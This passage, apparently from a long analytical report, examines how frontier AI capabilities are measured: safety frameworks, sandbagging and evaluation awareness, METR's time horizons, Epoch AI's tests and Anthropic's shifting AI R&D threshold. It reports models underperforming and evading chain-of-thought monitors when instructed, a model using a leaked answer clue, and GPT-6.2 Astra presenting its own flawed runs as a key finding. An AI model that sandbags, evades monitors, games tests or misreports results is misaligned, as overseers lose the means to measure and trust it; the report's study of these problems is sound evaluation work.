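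The developers' safety frameworks give outsiders little help in judging such efforts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds and how to measure them. A developer that adopted every competitor's best practice would have scored only 39% on that part, the lowest such figure for any part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development. They scored written commitments, so a developer that tests carefully without promising to would also do badly. But when commitments are this vague, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept them.

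A reasonable standard for "enough" is that testers try at least as hard as the people in the threat model would. For a novice, that might mean ordinary prompts, common tools and many attempts over several months. For a well-funded expert team, it would include custom scaffolding and further training. Testers also need a margin for techniques people discover after release, since Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can raise the risk while the model stays the same. They could also publish how the score rose as they added effort, because a score that was still rising when they stopped would show that they hadn't found the model's limit.

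By this standard, one of OpenAI's tests is weak evidence about the Critical level. OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science the railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra and asked them to try to elicit sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. It asked them to use "minimal and open-ended prompts", as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when looking for dangerous ideas. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is somewhat reassuring about novices, but the Critical threat model is about experts, who would have no reason to keep their prompts minimal.

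### When a model recognises a test or holds back

More effort helps only if the model is trying. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and it may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). These are separate problems, because a model can recognise a biology exam and still do its best, in which case its score fairly measures its ability. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, because a model might refuse dangerous requests during a test and answer them afterwards. The updated version's 100% refusal rate may have this weakness, but the filters' blocks do not, because they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

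Sandbagging undermines a finding of inability directly. Suppose testers think there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it has the ability and tries, it fails their test 10% of the time, and if it lacks the ability, it always fails. After a failure, the chance that it has the ability is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If there is also a 20% chance that a capable model would hold back, it would fail 28% of the time, because it fails whenever it holds back and in a tenth of the other cases. The same failed test would then leave a 22% chance that the model has the ability. Better prompts and tools can't remove this doubt, because even if a capable model never failed when it tried, the chance would still be about 17%. The numbers are invented, but the problem applies to any test where a low score is supposed to be reassuring. A success is much less affected,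 because a model can't fake a working exploit, although it can cheat by finding the answers.

Testers can look for signs of holding back in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI tested this by instructing GPT-6 Astra to underperform and evade the monitors, and the model did so without being detected. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. These results show what the models can do when prompted to, and they are not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in its biology tests. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. But because the models can evade monitoring, a clean chain of thought is now weaker evidence of honest effort.

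Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging in the biology results, where scores on the High tests fell slightly. The drop could also be due to chance or a change in style, like the shorter answers that lowered Mythos 5's scores. One of OpenAI's retired tests shows how hard it is to tell. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, and it was not supposed to know that only one did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored zero, as did its helpful-only version. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred that there was only one right answer from a variable whose name included "single_true". A model can score higher on such a test by noticing the clue, so the scores are a poor guide to either ability or effort.

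Further training is a more promising check, because a model that holds back has to keep failing while the training rewards it for correct answers. If its score jumps after too few examples to teach the skill, it probably already had the ability. Developers could also test their evaluators by training a model to hide a known ability and asking a team that hasn't been told about the ability to find it. If the team fails, that would suggest its other conclusions that a model lacks an ability deserve less trust.

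OpenAI's framework gave sandbagging a lower status than the dangers it can hide. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had placed sandbagging among its "Research Categories", for risks it did not yet understand or could not yet evaluate well, rather than among tracked risks such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. That classification accurately reflects the state of the science, but OpenAI's conclusion that a model is below Critical in biology already assumes that the model did its best on the tests.

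## METR's time horizon: ability expressed as hours of work

A score of 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test is hard to interpret without seeing the questions, and it can't sensibly be compared with a score on a hacking test. METR, the research group that ran the fixed research task described earlier, measures ability in hours of human work instead. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

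Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted to track how much AI systems can do on their own, because the worst things a system might do alone, such as developing a weapon or copying itself beyond human control, would be long, complicated projects.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can run unattended for two hours. A task also counts as long only if it can't be split into independent shorter ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each do one.

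### From task results to hours

METR starts by collecting tasks that a computer can mark. The original set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the right kind of file from a list of four, took people a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took about an hour, and greatly speeding up a program for testing financial trades took eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

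METR then pays people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates. In the original study, people failed 272 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR excluded the failed attempts when calculating task lengths.

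Next, METR gives a model suitable scaffolding and runs it about six times on each task. METR scores every run as a success or a failure, and if a task has a graded score, it sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the model cheated and decide whether to rescore them.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

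p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

This is the item response formula that Jo and Wilson discuss, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Exam designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from the answers people give. METR bases difficulty on how long a task takes people, so it can report ability in hours. The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. That was broadly true in 2025, when the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates.

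This is much less true of single tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

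### The choice of success rate

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the length of task it can do at that rate satisfies

0.6 × log₂(8 / t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

That makes log₂(8 / t) about 2.31, so the task has to be about 2.31 doublings shorter than eight hours, which makes it about 1.6 hours long. The same calculation gives a horizon for any other success rate.

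| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 40 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 90% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes |

All of these figures describe one model's results. A company could truthfully advertise that the model sometimes completes a week's work, and a sceptic could reply that it is dependable only for about two minutes' work. The gap is realistic, at least in the middle of the table, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

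METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons but not a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks would make the result unreliable. If one task in fifty is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect model scores 98%.

An attacker who can check results and retry, as in the earlier one-in-twenty example, may need only a low success rate. A developer that wants to rule out a danger may therefore need to look at time horizons for success rates below 50%. These horizons are longer, and testers have the fewest tasks to check them with.

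### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026): Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because a model has to fail a fair number of long tasks before anyone can tell where its success rate drops to half. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

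On 20 November METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In the original 2025 paper, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

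The new figures are not fully consistent with the old ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from there, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 50 hours instead of 27. The most likely reason is that the tasks changed, since the same model can have different horizons on different task sets, but METR may also not have tested every leading model. Either way, it would be a mistake to fit one trend line to both sets of figures.

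Cotra's forecasts show how much this can matter. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. But her January guess looks rather good when horizons are measured on the new tasks.

METR also added tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon on coding does not show whether a model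 can do 27 hours of this kind of work.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on them didn't surprise him.

### The cost of timing people

Capabilities are getting harder to measure partly because METR needs people to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours each, with two people attempting every one. This would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

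Two timings per task would still be weak support for the result, because some attempts would fail and people differ widely in speed. It would be cheaper for METR to ask experts to estimate the times, but then the hours on the chart would be partly guesses. Cotra notes that estimates are more common for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

The tasks also go out of date quickly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models would reach a horizon four times as long as today's in about seven months. Designing a set of week-long tasks, finding people to do them and checking the results could take most of that time.

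Open-ended tasks pose a different problem, because a competent person has to read each answer and reasonable people may disagree about whether an idea for an experiment is good. If METR used only tasks that a computer can score, it would increasingly be testing what models already do well.

### How far the numbers move

METR's update includes robustness checks, and METR and outside analysts had already examined the earlier data in some detail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The results had become more sensitive to modelling assumptions as models solved more of the tasks.

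METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may come from very few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, and found that it widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

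The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and asks for the data to check. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average contractor would need, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports.

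Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

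So when models were passing through that range, a modest gain in ability could multiply the horizon several times, and some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from the scale. The leading models are now well past 30 minutes, so this objection applies less to recent growth. Fithian found the relationship close to METR's assumption outside that range, but recommends checking it again whenever someone adds longer tasks.

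### Whose hours, and what kind of work

A contractor new to a program needs time to understand it, while its maintainer may already know where the fault is. Kwa and colleagues gave both groups some tasks from METR's own codebase, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

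METR advises readers to think of the 27 hours as the time a new employee or a freelancer with little background would need. If the same ratios applied to the new tasks, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take someone who knew the project well between one and a half and five and a half hours. This estimate is rough because the comparison used few tasks, but it is one reason a model with a horizon of more than three working days can't simply take over three days of an experienced engineer's job.

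Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. Horizons had grown exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A software horizon is therefore weak evidence about ability in biology, and Active Site's trial showed how much of a laboratory task can go wrong away from a computer.

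METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite end, and they don't involve persuading a colleague or finding out what a client wants. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. METR later found that models performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

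One reason to expect this gap to last is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. METR measures its time horizon on the same kind of task, so a doubling time of 3.6 months may be accurate for that work but too fast for everything else.

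### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI instead gave models the work its own staff do, including designing charts and planning research. Staff marked the results by hand, against the standard they apply to each other. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. (Kelly Hong of Epoch AI is not the lead author of the laboratory trial.) In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

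Hong, Burnham and Bye argue that this doesn't put the models two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may be getting the easy marks. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code had run and produced numbers, so an automatic marker might well have missed the problem.

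In November Epoch AI published results for six models, including the two that lead its index of general ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models met the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

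"None" describes only a selection of Epoch AI's work. In October Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that models can do is sensible if the aim is to track the remaining difficulties, but models will then fail the tasks that are left. The staff standard is also demanding, and a result that falls short of it can still save somebody a day of work.

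A model can have a 27-hour horizon on well-specified software tasks and still be unable to produce a research plan that its employer would accept, so Epoch AI's study and METR's update are less contradictory than they look. Which result is more relevant to a dangerous capability depends on whether the harmful project is more like the software tasks or the research plan. Breaking into a server has a definite result that a program can check, while running a long covert operation or choosing what AI research to do next depends much more on judgment.

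### The trend and the level

METR favors the measure partly because of its range. Most benchmarks are useful for a year or two, with every model scoring close to zero before that and close to 100% after it. Time horizons let METR put GPT-2, which in 2019 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, on the same scale as models that can do tasks of many hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but she thinks human time is the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

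METR also trusts the trend more than any single horizon. If the task set contains unusually easy tasks, all the models look better, but the slope of the line changes little. Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend would matter even if every horizon were ten times too long. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which is nearly two years of progress at the 2025 rate and one year at 3.6 months per doubling.

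This argument fails if AI is improving more slowly at real work than at test tasks, as Ramez Naam thinks it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use with horizons that others extrapolated from METR's chart using Epoch AI's index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal figures assume the speed of the companies' own engineers, much of this gap could come from differences in speed like those METR found between contractors and maintainers, which were as large as 18 times.

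Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But four months is little more than one doubling at METR's rate, and people may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models were improving at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, but all those tasks were marked automatically. Another year of internal company figures would be much better evidence either way.

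An error of a factor of two or three in a model's time horizon shifts a forecast by only a few months, but it could put the model on either side of a threshold when a developer is deciding whether to release it. METR itself relied heavily on confidential evidence from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

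## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

METR went to Anthropic to find out whether AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and by how much. Anthropic has had a capability threshold for this kind of speedup since October 2024. The threshold matters even if nobody misuses a model, because if AI research goes fast enough, models could gain dangerous abilities of every kind before anyone has tested for them or built safeguards.

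Anthropic has redefined the threshold several times as its models have improved. In its 9 November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still did not declare that any model had met the threshold. By then, it had warned investors that a model might do so soon, and Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued that one already had.

### Replacing an entry-level researcher

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better methods for using it.

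If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, even though it had concluded that the model was below it.

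The evidence about Opus 4.6 included a survey of Anthropic staff who used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR judged the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied on internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which the public could see.

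METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a whole field of research.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question, and 3 times in their speed. METR had tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were that large. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses a system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, so half reported no more than a doubling and some reported far more. Anyone using such a survey to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold has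 to decide which estimates to believe.

### The February rewrite

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced both thresholds with one. A model would reach the new threshold if it compressed two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5 this way. It dropped the threshold based on an entry-level researcher and the commitment to write an affirmative case.

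Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it, which looks bad, but the change was part of a comprehensive rewrite that must have taken much longer than two weeks to prepare. The rewrite also removed Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers had understood that commitment as a promise to pause if necessary.

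Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

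Anthropic's other reason is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could bring very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk. If a declaration has less severe consequences, the company should find it easier to admit what its models can do.

That is a problem for any company that assesses its own products. But part of the protection came from the burden that reaching the threshold placed on the company. If reaching a threshold changes little, a company can easily admit that it has done so, but the admission does little to reduce the danger.

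Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, assessed the rewrite for the research organisation GovAI. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for certain releases. If the problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, they thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

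Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. The old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that the company would pause, and feared that it would instead invoke this clause and argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred that it openly admit it couldn't keep the promise. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match better ones that competitors introduce at similar cost.

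A remaining worry was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it has to get an outside review only under narrow conditions. The argument from honesty works only if Anthropic declares a threshold met when the evidence supports doing so.

### What has to double

In April Anthropic clarified that compressing two years of progress into one means that models improve twice as fast, not that researchers get twice as much done. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods triple what each unit of computing power achieves, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means making that gain in one year.

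This choice makes the threshold much harder to reach. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a similar figure to estimate how much more the company's researchers get done. Their research output needn't have grown as much as the code, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, Anthropic would have met a threshold based on productivity by the summer, but could still conclude that it hadn't met the one based on progress.

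The April version added that models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A year earlier, the ability to replace one junior researcher would have been enough to meet the lower threshold.

Anthropic changed the comparison in July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

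| In force from | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025, AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| March 2025, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace expected without AI's help |
| July 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling both the pace expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before it |

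Suppose models used to improve by ten points a year on some scale, but new ideas have become so hard to find that researchers working without AI would now add only five. With AI's help, they still add ten. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the April comparison, but no faster than before, so it fails the July one. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace could be a good reason to expect that pace to continue.

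This is reasonable but incomplete. In the example, AI accounts for half of all progress, and if people were held back by a temporary obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, the pace could jump once that obstacle cleared. The July version also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could". Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

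### Just under two

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's index of general ability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of how Anthropic used the method for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the internal version at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores over time and fits one straight line up to a chosen model and another after it:

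acceleration = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line

A ratio of 2 means that models gain as many points in one year as they used to gain in two. The ratio depends on where the analyst splits the data, and it can't show why progress sped up. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, according to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

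By August, Anthropic was stating publicly in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public version with the private one, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

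METR read the private version and used one of its leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is hard to dispute, because a difference of 0.03 is far too small to measure here. The public wording turned an uncertain estimate into a statement that the company was below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The two conclusions are compatible, since a useful early warning should come before the risk is high.

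### METR's assessment

METR published its own study of the acceleration on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

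METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimates vary considerably:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

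In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. A year at twice the normal pace would bring an 81-fold gain, and a year at 1.9 times the normal pace would bring roughly a 65-fold gain.

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR could not determine which was right. It also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and the contrast between its coding tasks and Epoch AI's research tasks is a good reason not to extend that conclusion to every kind of work.

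Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. An outside evaluator without access to those models might have missed the acceleration.

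METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and guesses that the share is about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't properly check these last judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

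Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so the redactions don't mean that METR had conclusive proof it couldn't publish. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask to see the full report. That would let someone outside the two organisations judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

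### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra didn't work on METR's assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she uses a three-step calculation to argue that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold.

It begins with the two sources of progress, more training compute and better methods. Researchers work on the methods, and AI's help with research doesn't make training compute grow any faster. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose methods account for a share f of normal progress. To double the total, they have to improve faster by a factor of

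1 + 1/f

If methods and compute normally contribute equally, f is 1/2 and methods have to improve 3 times as fast. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better methods also takes more than researchers' time, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

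pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the pace of discovery takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

Finally, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Normal hiring and growth in compute used to make up for ideas getting harder to find, but only at the old pace. To sustain a faster pace, AI's help has to keep growing. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the speed-up at that point would be perhaps 10 times, as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed for everyone else. This differs from having a team ten times as large, which would spend much of its time on coordination.

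She calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. The next table uses her range for how much faster methods have to improve, but with different weights for labour in the formula.

| Weight of labour | Methods improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
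| One-third | 8.0 | 15.6 | 27 |

Before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the required labour speed-up could be from about 3 to 27 times. Cotra's broader point holds across this range, because every figure is larger than two. It also holds if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because her assumptions, with equal contributions from methods and compute, still imply a labour speed-up of about 3.2 times.

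*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, concerns a smaller figure for an earlier model. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic as much as if its whole technical staff worked four times as fast. By Cotra's formula, even that much help would make progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. If Redwood was right, the speed-up must have grown a great deal since then for Cotra's estimate to be correct.

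Cotra was also surprised by how close her figure of 10 was to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from their internal models. This agreement adds little support for her figure, because METR's work on surveys suggests that people overestimate such gains. But even a sixfold gain, half of what staff report, would be enough to double the pace of progress under many of the assumptions in the table.

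The April clarification makes a large difference. By the same arithmetic, if methods and compute contribute equally, doubling what researchers get done makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A company could therefore far more than double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold.

### Whether Anthropic has met it

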